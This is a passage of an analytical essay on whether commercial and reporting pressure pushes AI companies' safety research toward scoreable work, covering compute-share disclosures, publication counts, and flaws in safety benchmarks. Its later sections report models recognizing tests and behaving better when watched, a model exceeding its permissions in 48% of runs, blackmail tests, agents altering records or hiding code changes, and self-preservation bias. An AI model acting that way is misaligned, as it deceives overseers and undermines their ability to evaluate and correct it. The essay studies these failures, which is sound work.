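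These companies filed between 1985 and 2003, and almost a third of the withdrawals came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. The estimate describes companies that might change their plans after a few bad weeks in the market, and a company that investors were very eager to own might behave differently. We also can't repeat Bernstein's comparison with only one company in each group, Anthropic and OpenAI.

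*The Long and the Short of It* (2019) gives a more favorable picture of listed companies. It used American corporate tax returns to compare them with similar private companies, and found that the listed companies invested more, especially in research and development. Individual companies also put a larger share of their investment into research after listing, and cut back on research if they later went private. Listed companies can more easily raise money for projects that a bank wouldn't accept as security for a loan.

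Both findings could be true. A newly listed company could double its research budget, spend most of the new money improving products it already sells, and lose a few of its most original inventors. Its average patent would become less important despite the higher spending. *Going Public* (2015) predicts this combination, with companies introducing more innovations but fewer breakthroughs after they list.

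Easier financing seems to help most in industries that depend on outside money. AI development does, but a lack of money probably wasn't what limited Anthropic's safety research before the company listed. Departures may be the bigger risk, since listing could make experienced researchers rich enough to leave. A testing team can hand its procedures to new staff, but on an uncertain project, much of the knowledge may exist only in the heads of the three people working on it.

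### What finance chiefs admit

Company data can show that research changed, but rarely what managers were thinking. In late 2003, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked managers directly, surveying 401 financial executives and interviewing another 20 for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005).

About 80% of the executives said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. Fifty-five percent would avoid starting a very valuable project if it meant missing analysts' forecasts for the quarter, and 78% would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

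These answers are striking because they are embarrassing, and an executive has little to gain by telling a professor that she would harm her own company to satisfy analysts. Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* reports that the researchers were surprised to find executives admitting to changes in how they ran the business rather than accounting adjustments. This may partly be because a wave of accounting scandals had just ended in criminal trials, while cutting a research budget is legal.

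The survey question behind the 80% figure grouped research with advertising and maintenance, so executives who would cut only advertising could truthfully have said yes. The figure is often misquoted as the share who would cut research. The survey also asked what executives would do rather than what they had done, and didn't ask how much they would cut.

For an AI company, the answers are most relevant to the total safety budget. A finance chief who needs to save $50 million by the end of March may ask every department for cuts without knowing what any safety team is working on. The head of safety would then probably pause an eighteen-month study before cutting the tests needed for the next launch.

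### From patents to safety research

Among these results, the effect of closing projects early seems the most likely to carry over to AI companies. People in the laboratory explored much less when a bad start could end the game, and this didn't depend on the game being about lemonade. The biology study is consistent with this, though selection could explain some or all of its result. Researchers in AI companies can also tell when their project might be cancelled at its next review, and can choose work that is less likely to fail.

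The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. The Howard Hughes scientists had five years in a field where the basic methods and the organisms stayed fairly stable. A safety researcher with the same freedom might find that her model is obsolete after six months and that after two years the company trains its models differently. These changes could make long projects less valuable than they are in biology, but they could also make it more valuable to protect work on the few questions that matter for every new model, such as whether it has hidden goals.

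Differences in motive could make these effects smaller or larger in AI safety research. Many safety researchers would explore even without a reward, which the lemonade sellers had less reason to do. But many companies in these studies seem to have given up good projects even though they would have kept the profits. Much of the benefit of safety research goes to others, so we should expect AI companies to give it up more readily.

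Measurement is a more basic problem. None of these studies observed safety research, and most used proxy measures that are open to the same objections as a refusal rate. A company may patent fewer inventions because it prefers to keep them secret. Papers on popular topics get more citations, and a scientist can raise her paper count by splitting one result into three papers. If reporting pressure moved an AI company's researchers from studying hidden goals to running refusal tests, they would probably publish more papers, and someone who measured research by counting papers would conclude that the pressure had been good for it.

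The proxies also leave out the work that matters most here, which is safety research that may never get an agreed score. A brilliant biology paper gets its citations within a few years, so the economists could wait and then count the highly cited papers. Their results therefore apply best to research that takes a long time to show success. Some uncertain safety research may never show it clearly, because a method that finds no hidden goals in a model gives the same result whether the model has none or the method doesn't work. The factory study comes closest to this situation because managers couldn't see quality, but the economists could send in inspectors, who found that quality had fallen.

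DellaVigna and Pope asked researchers to predict how well experimental results would hold up when the design changed. Their forecasts weren't very informative, and assuming that the results would stay the same worked better. That gives some reason to take the lemonade stand results seriously, but the gap between two versions of an experiment is much smaller than the gap between a one-hour game and a research career.

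An AI company could run a more relevant experiment by comparing its own safety projects with each other. It could take twenty uncertain projects and choose ten at random to keep their staff and chips for two years, whatever happened. Managers would review the other ten every quarter and could close them. At the end, outside researchers who didn't know which projects had been protected could judge what each group had learned, including from whatever the closed teams did next. With only twenty projects, the experiment could detect only a large difference, and the judges might disagree about what counts as progress.

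## Measurements of how much effort AI companies give to safety research

The most direct measurement of an AI company's safety effort comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post published on September 17, 2026. The company reported how much of its AI research its Claude models do, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It estimated that between July 13 and 20, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven part of that computing.

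### What Anthropic counted

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as Anthropic's examples of safety work. Anthropic counts work split evenly between safety and capability as capability, which lowers the safety figure. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports this rule, and Business Today notes that the company calls its estimates conservative.

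Someone still has to decide which projects serve both aims equally. Suppose a team trains a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Customers want such a model, and it is also less likely to mislead the people overseeing it. One employee might call the project mainly safety, while another might call it an even mix. If the project used 1% of research computing, the choice of label would change the published share from 6% to 7%.

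Press reports disagree about what the 12% measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all research computing that was AI-driven. Infobae, KSL, Business Today and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* describe it as the share of AI-driven computing that went to safety. The second reading is almost certainly right. Infobae and Globes published it within a day of the post, while EconoTimes wrote in late October. Ghaffary also reported a range of 6% to 12% depending on the type of research, which only makes sense if both numbers are safety shares. She called the work "safety monitoring", but that term is too narrow because the work includes interpretability.

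On this reading, AI-driven work probably used less than half of Anthropic's research computing. If it had used half, 12% of that half would account for the full 6% of the total that went to safety, leaving none for safety work led by people. If it used a quarter, 4% of the rest went to safety.

The percentages also imply that safety computing was roughly twice as likely to be AI-driven as capability computing. One possible reason is that the largest training runs are capability work and may not count as AI-driven. Another is that agents do best on problems whose solutions can be scored, like the one nine of them worked on in April. If safety teams mostly give agents such problems, the AI-driven part of safety research is easier to measure than the rest. Anthropic's two numbers fit either explanation.

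Data from one week can't show a trend, and that week may not be typical. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research computing in one week, 6 of them for safety, and a large training run adds 50 units the next week. The safety share falls to 4%, although the safety teams' work hasn't changed. Anthropic has said it will keep publishing these measurements and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. An average over each quarter would be more useful than a few sample weeks, because a company that knew the reporting week in advance could schedule its biggest safety experiments for that week.

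### How the counting rule can reverse a trend

Counting dual-purpose work can change whether a company's safety effort appears to rise or fall. For example, a hypothetical company might put 6% of its research computing into work that only serves safety and 10% into dual-purpose work this year, then 5% and 14% next year. Its safety share would fall from 6% to 5% without dual-purpose work, but rise from 16% to 19% with it.

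| How much dual-purpose work counts as safety | Safety share this year | Safety share next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 5% |
| Half | 11% | 12% |
| All | 16% | 19% |

The company could truthfully report that its safety share fell by a sixth or that it rose by almost a fifth. We should expect commercial pressure to cause this kind of change, since customers pay for dual-purpose work and not for research into hidden goals. Only a strict rule for what counts as safety research would reveal it. Publishing the pure and dual-purpose shares separately would let readers apply whichever rule they liked.

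The rule for what counts as safety research matters even more when comparing companies. Two companies that divide their computing identically could report 6% and 16% if they use different rules. Anthropic's rule is fairly strict, but its share might be even lower under the rule that Dean and Larsen suggest.

A share can also fall while the amount of safety research grows. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Suppose safety's share of computing falls from 12% to 6% in a year when total computing quadruples. Safety researchers then have twice as much computing as before. They can run twice as many experiments if they study the same small models every year, but only half as many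 if they need to study the newest model and each experiment on it needs four times as much computing.

### Figures from other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published measurements of the share of their compute that goes to safety. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent was a promise about future compute use rather than a measurement. Anthropic has suggested that other developers regularly publish comparable figures, but Business Today reports that the company also acknowledged there is no standard method.

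Companies could report how their researchers spend their time as well as how they divide computing power. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track researchers' time, among other measures, to find out whether automated research speeds up capability more than safety. Existing data may not show this, because it comes mostly from tests of what models can do. For safety research that depends more on people than on chips, time records would be a better measure than computing power. They would also be easier to skew, because researchers who work on projects that serve both safety and capability have to decide how much of their time to count as safety.

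### Counting publications

Companies publish little about their internal effort, so outsiders count published research. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles and dates of 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capability or something else, then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

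In Finke's counts, safety's share of posts had fallen steadily at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. This didn't fit well with a ranking he described as common among people who work on AI safety, which puts Anthropic first and OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied behind it. Finke concluded that someone judging the companies only by their recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI as equals. He warned against reading much into Google DeepMind's position, because its index lists papers of every kind, while the other two companies choose what to feature on their websites.

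The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts cover five years, or about 17 a year. If half of one year's posts were about safety, the margin of error on that share would be about 24 percentage points. Finke noted that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

Readers who commented on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety work. Finke agreed and said he would probably need to do a second version. Including the blog might reduce Anthropic's apparent decline, if more of its safety posts have moved there over time.

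The other objection was that leading companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company finishes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects in a year, and publishes 15 of each. Half of its papers are about safety, although safety was only a fifth of its work. If it publishes 15 safety papers but only five capability papers the next year, the safety share of its papers rises to 75% with no change in its research. Google DeepMind looks worse on this measure partly because it publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its main language models. Finke replied that he expected successful results to appear eventually, perhaps after six months, but the commenter thought only internal data could answer the question.

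The objection is convincing for comparisons of safety research with capability research, but less so for comparisons between kinds of safety research, because companies publish safety research more freely. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. They also considered how much incentive companies had to pursue each approach. Three approaches had few or no papers and seemed unlikely to attract much more corporate interest: building misaligned models on purpose to study them, making groups of AI systems safe when they interact, and designing systems to be safe from the start.

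The paper counts are some evidence that companies neglect safety research they have little incentive to do. But the categories don't match the division between measurable and uncertain work. Interpretability, for instance, includes both an open-ended search for hidden goals and a contest to find goals that someone has planted. Papers also leave out most failures, so counting papers probably overstates how much of the effort goes to testing.

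### Counting people

Headcounts cover failed projects as well, because they include researchers whether or not they find anything. Like computing shares, though, they depend on what counts as safety work. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Asked by a reader how large the team was, Shah answered that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on whom one counted. That range excluded colleagues who worked on the safety of existing products.

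Those growth rates show that the company was adding safety researchers, but we would need to know how fast its capability teams grew to tell whether safety's share was rising. Headcounts also leave out how much computing power researchers have and how they spend their time. A team of 40 with few chips may learn less than a team of 20 with plenty, and a researcher who spends the month before every launch running tests still counts as a full-time interpretability researcher.

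Job advertisements are easier to collect, and outsiders can track them weekly. They show the jobs a company wants to fill, which can be very different from the work its current staff do. An advertisement for a safety researcher may stay up for a year because few people have the skills, so a company that struggles to hire can look more committed than one that hires quickly. A single advertisement may also cover ten jobs. Most importantly for this topic, a company can move five people from a long study to pre-launch testing without advertising anything.

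### How much others think companies should spend

Bengio and colleagues propose the most specific minimum for safety research, a third of AI research budgets. The AI Futures Project would also set a minimum share for customers and a monthly ceiling on risk. IFP, a think tank in Washington, prefers a policy that would apply once automated AI research passed a threshold of severe risk. It would encourage companies to move resources from the risky activities into either wider use of AI or research that makes automation safer.

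| Figure | Safety's share | Of what | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 13–20, 2026 | About 6% | Computing for AI research and development | Company's own estimate |
| Anthropic, same week | About 12% | The AI-driven part of that computing | Company's own estimate |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Computing secured by then, over four years | Pledge |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | AI research budgets | Proposal |
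| Gan, starting point | 5% | All computing | Assumption |

These totals differ too much for us to subtract one row from another. A research budget, for example, includes salaries as well as computing. Suppose computing makes up 80% of a company's AI research budget and staff the other 20%, and 6% of the computing goes to safety. Even if every researcher worked on safety, safety's share of the budget would be only about 25%. The company couldn't reach a third by hiring or reassigning people alone. It would also have to give safety more of its computing.

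Gan starts by assuming that a company puts 50% of its computing into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety therefore gets 5 of the 55 points that go to research, or about 9%, which is more generous than the 5% figure suggests. Anthropic's estimate is 6%.

### What more safety computing might buy

Gan models where extra computing for safety should come from. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top human experts, while computing power doubles every six months. A regulator can move computing into safety research within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, and no stage of AI progress may arrive more than 12 months late.

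Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the risk at every later date. In the main scenario, the speed of learning depends on safety's share of computing, s:

speed = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

At the starting share of 5%, the speed of learning is 1. The first half of the formula represents learning that needs no dedicated computing, such as what a company learns by studying models it has already released. The square root makes each extra chip less useful than the last. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

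If customers give up computing at a constant rate, the limit on lost services allows a safety share of 14.77%. This is almost three times the share, and it makes learning about 36% faster. The regulator can do better by spending more of the safety computing early, because knowledge gained in the second month protects against everything that happens afterwards. With that timing, a 75% probability of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% probability falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well would improve these results by less than one percentage point.

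That last finding may seem surprising, because taking computing from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each more dangerous system arrives. At the allocation with a 14.77% safety share, a unit of computing taken from capability research reduces total risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

But slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees when it finishes. How much service they lose through this delay depends on how many of those chips they can use. If customers can use up to 95% of the computing once capability research has finished, taking chips from them reduces risk more per unit of lost service than taking chips from capability research (0.084 compared with 0.062, in the model's units of risk). If customers can never use more than 45%, taking chips from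 capability research is better, at 0.111. The two sources are equally good if customers can use up to 63.5%.

The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of computing instead of 50%. From Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan estimates that at least 73% of the company's computing spending did not go to serving paying customers. With those figures, slowing capability research would be the cheaper way to fund safety, even if customers could use every chip this freed. The main scenario's advice to take chips from customers may therefore not suit Anthropic, the only company whose accounts Gan used.

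All of these results assume that safety research works. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which is the AI Futures Project's judgment of what a stricter safety regime would achieve. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, slowing capability research would increase the risk, because the company would spend longer with dangerous systems without learning enough to compensate. The model also assumes that the regulator can observe how a company uses its chips and enforce limits on that use. In the baseline, safety knowledge never goes out of date, although a method developed for one generation of models may fail on the next.

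The model also assumes that safety computing produces a little more knowledge every month, an assumption that matters particularly for uncertain research. An 18-month study of hidden goals may produce nothing useful until it ends. If it started on the first day of Gan's 18-month period, it would protect nobody during that period. A regulator who trusted this timeline would probably fund work that finishes sooner. So would a research director who expects extremely capable AI within two years, even if no investor or regulator asked her for a report. Some of the movement towards measurable work that looks like a response to reporting may therefore come from beliefs about how little time is left.

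### What the 6% contains

Almost none of these measurements separate measurable safety research from uncertain research. Two companies could each report that 6% of their research computing goes to safety, even if one uses five of those six percentage points for tests of its next release and the other uses only two. The first company could also have moved three points from uncertain research to tests since last year without changing its published share.

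Dean and Larsen's disclosure plan could reveal some of this difference. Along with its computing shares, each company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 research projects that it doesn't count as capability work, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. Readers could then check which of the safety projects had an agreed score. If all 30 were safety projects and half had no score, the true share of computing going to unscored projects would probably be between about 32% and 68%. Reports every two weeks would narrow that range over time. But projects that use few chips would rarely appear in the sample, and they may include some of the most uncertain research.

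The company itself could do better, because it can look at every project. Anthropic has already separated its safety work from its capability work for one week. It could also ask whether each safety team expects a scorable result from its project before the next model release. It could measure researchers' time in the same way, so that theorists who use few chips would count too.

The July week came four months before Anthropic's shares began trading. If the company still has the records, it could answer that question for July 2026 and again for July 2027. A large fall in the uncertain share would be the first direct evidence that an AI company's safety research had moved in the direction the economic models predict. It would not prove that quarterly reporting caused the change, since Anthropic's models, staff and research methods will also have changed by then.

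## Tests of whether safety scores measure safety

If reporting does move researchers towards work they can score, the harm depends on how well the scores measure safety. With a poor measure, a company could spend years raising its scores without making its models much safer. Researchers have mostly studied how well scores measure safety by testing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

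### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than how capable a model is. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put them all on the same scale. They then combined them into one number:

capability score = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … + w12·z12

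Each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, chooses the weights w so that the combined score spreads the models out as much as possible. This score captured 71% of the variation in the models' results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

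| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
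| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the first four safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least that strongly. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability.

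How a test is scored can matter as much as what it covers. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence, while model B answers 90% correctly and always reports 90%. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly. But on the Brier score, a common measure of this match on which lower is better, A gets 0.24 and B gets 0.09. B scores better only because it answers more questions correctly. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20.

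A company could therefore train a larger model, do no new safety research, and accurately report higher scores for ethics and truthfulness. The paper calls this safetywashing, and it can happen without any intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind used part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators had included that part as a comparison and scores on it had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

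The high correlation between safety scores and capability probably doesn't arise mainly because the companies that build the most capable models do the most safety training. TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability among base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants.

### When capability does reduce harm

Someone could object that it doesn't matter why a score rises. If a better model makes fewer mistakes about medicine doses, patients are safer whichever team deserves the credit. Ren and colleagues accept that capability prevents some accidents, and conclude that safety researchers should leave such problems to ordinary progress and work on those that will remain. On this view, a high correlation is useful for deciding what not to fund.

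Later work supports part of the reply. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, models that followed instructions better also generally behaved more safely. But *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

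A model's safety score can rise while the model becomes more dangerous. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) breaks down the rate at which models produce safe robot plans into the share of plans that would work and the share of workable plans that avoid the hazard. Larger open models produced far more workable plans but were hardly better at avoiding hazards. Suppose a model's share of workable plans rises from 40% to 80%, and half of them still avoid the hazard. Its safety score doubles from 20% to 40%, but so does the share of plans that would work and cause harm.

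### Tests with the same name

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) extended this research to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They first tested whether benchmarks described as measuring the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content often didn't, and some pairs gave nearly unrelated or opposite rankings.

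Two good tests of refusal could disagree about a model that refuses to help with weapons but writes insults, so disagreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. But it makes their average hard to interpret. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that people commonly read the average of five benchmarks in a suite called HELM Safety as a measurement of a model's safety.

Desai and colleagues also confirmed the problem in BBQ, a bias benchmark. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ matched their results on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their results on other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models.

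Refusal benchmarks did better on another check. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the benchmarks for these two tendencies were clearly distinct. A company that reports both rates can't improve its results just by making its model refuse everything.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without such a check. The R-Judge benchmark tests whether models can identify unsafe behavior in records of what agents did, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure. That would beat five of the 21 models tested, even though those five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

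AgentHarm, another benchmark in the study, counts a model as safe if it tries to do something harmful and fails. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of the 18 models compared and was one of the weakest on a test of scientific knowledge. It may have refused more often or been less able to cause harm.

### What the benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 81% covered only risks that people already knew about and could test with predetermined prompts or triggers. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behavior. This limits what a company can learn from a good score, even if the score is accurate.

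In addition, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, which ignore how serious a failure is and how often users make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Yu and colleagues combined these rates with the frequency of such requests in real conversations. On those figures, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a hateful one about once in 15,000, or about six times as often. Deciding which kind of failure does more damage would still require judgment.

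Language-model benchmarks in general share these weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that only about half of the papers discussed whether their benchmark was valid. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a company can present a two-point rise as progress when the score might have fallen on a second run.

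### Scores that reach their ceiling

A good benchmark can also stop being useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and we can no longer reliably tell them apart. In one test by Wang and colleagues, half of the 22 models refused every harmful request when the attacker used a single well-known jailbreak. With two more jailbreaks added, no model had a perfect average.

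A team using the first version could not have raised its score any further, although its model was still vulnerable. Saturation therefore gives researchers a reason either to write harder tests, which is useful, or to switch to another score that can still rise.

It's hard to say how quickly safety benchmarks saturate. Desai and colleagues dropped only four of their 56 benchmarks as saturated, but their check compared the best model with the median one. A benchmark could pass that check and still not separate the three leading models, which is the comparison companies care about. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of benchmark developers, cites earlier findings that saturation and leaked test questions have made many public benchmarks invalid.

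### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave better in tests, as a driver slows down near a speed camera.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether someone needed the answer for a real task. Because some questions work better on some models, they used a fifth of the data to choose each model's questions.

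Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The real records came from public sources, so the models might do better or worse on a company's own traffic.

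This experiment shows that models can recognize tests when asked to, but not that recognizing a test changes their behavior. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals of evaluation awareness. The model then became modestly more willing to help with misuse, while most other measures changed little. Anthropic also offered the innocent explanation that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots malicious requests in real use.

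Other results are mixed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one model showed less self-preservation both when researchers suppressed its awareness and when they strengthened it. The results varied a lot, but this pattern suggests that interfering with a model's internal signals can change its behavior for reasons unrelated to awareness. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that a model's behavior also depends on what it thinks the test is for. Their model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took them for a test of its ability than when it took them for a test of its limits.

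### Before-and-after comparisons

Evaluation awareness can distort the trend in safety scores as well as their level if models recognize tests more often over time. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it recognizes as tests and in 20% of all others. If it recognizes a fifth of the tests, it misbehaves in 16.4% of tests overall. If it recognizes four-fifths, that rate falls by about two-thirds, to 5.6%, even though its behavior with real users hasn't changed.

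OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra probably recognized a closely related test, if not the same one, because it reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. Astra also behaved well in the other runs, which is some evidence in its favor, although a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

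Even without evaluation awareness, finding zero failures does not show that a model's failure rate is zero. If a model passes all of 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Some companies have withheld results they didn't trust. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it wouldn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests involving blackmail and murder, because the model often recognized the tests and the company didn't trust its behavior in them to be representative. That was sensible, but a company under pressure to show progress would have a reason to publish such scores.

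A fairer comparison would suppress evaluation awareness in both the old and the new model. Anthropic suppressed it only in the new model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that this model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. If the suppression worked, this suggests that at least part of the improvement was real. But in the earlier experiment on Opus 4.6, suppression reduced how often the model mentioned being tested more than it reduced unspoken awareness.

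### Subtracting capability

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A company could also report how much higher its model scores than models of similar capability. If those models usually score 80 and the new one scores 84, only the extra four points would be possible evidence of safety work.

This test is inexpensive for a large company. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on an advanced chip to run all their benchmarks, and they published the results so that others can compare a new benchmark with those results at relatively low cost.

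The adjustment needs many models to be reliable. When Wang and colleagues compared one safety score with general knowledge, the correlation was 0.85 for their first nine models but 0.16 for 20. In a separate comparison drawn from an expanded group of 41 models, those with similar knowledge but different developers had noticeably different safety scores. Developers' choices therefore seem to affect the scores, which is encouraging, but the study can't show which choices mattered.

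But subtracting capability also removes real safety gains. If a safety team invents a training method that makes a model both more honest and more capable, the adjusted score will understate the team's success. A score can also be unrelated to capability without measuring safety, so even scores assigned by coin toss would pass that part of the test.

### Tests the developer hasn't seen

A held-out test, which a company can't use in training, guards against the simplest kind of cheating, in which a model learns the answers or engineers adjust the model until it passes. Someone outside the company has to write the test and keep it secret. They also have to replace it regularly, because a company can still get an inflated score by trying ten versions of a model on the same hidden test and releasing the best. But secrecy stops other researchers from checking whether the questions are any good.

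New tests can find problems that old ones miss. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but a post on its Alignment Science blog presents new cases in which agents altered records or hid a code change. Someone who followed only the old score would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

A model can recognize that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test. One way to make this harder is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the original conversation remained even after they replaced the last nine messages.

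Checking real conversations is also a slow way to find rare failures. To be reasonably confident that something happens less than once in a million conversations, a company would have to check about three million without finding a case. It would need a reliable way to recognize the failure, too.

### Planting faults

The previous remedies test models. Planting known faults tests the people and methods that search for them.

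Suppose one team trains 20 models, each with a different hidden goal, and another team finds 14 of the goals. The second team then uses the same method on a real model and finds nothing. We can estimate from the exercise that the method finds 70% of hidden goals. If we had thought there was a 10% chance that the real model had a hidden goal, that chance falls to about 3%.

Because the estimate comes from only 20 models, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Each model also takes computing power and staff time. The people who plant the goals may also be the ones best able to find them.

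The bigger problem is that a goal that arises by accident in training may be harder to find than one that a colleague planted. If the team would find only 20% of natural goals, a search that finds nothing lowers the 10% chance only to about 8%. A team that practices on planted goals will also get better at finding that kind specifically. The exercise is more useful for showing that a method doesn't work than for showing that a model is safe.

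### Which scores deserve trust

Work against known kinds of misuse has the best measures. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between models' safety on AgentHarm and their resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so they should agree, but many safety benchmarks don't agree even with others that measure similar behavior. A company that regularly adds new attacks and also counts unnecessary refusals can learn a lot from these scores. Companies can also measure fairly well whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether they have removed particular dangerous knowledge from a model.

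Measures of how a model behaves when it acts on its own are weaker. They can reveal a fault, because a model that attempts blackmail in a test has shown that it can, but they are much less reliable as evidence that a fault is gone, particularly if the newer model is better at recognizing tests.

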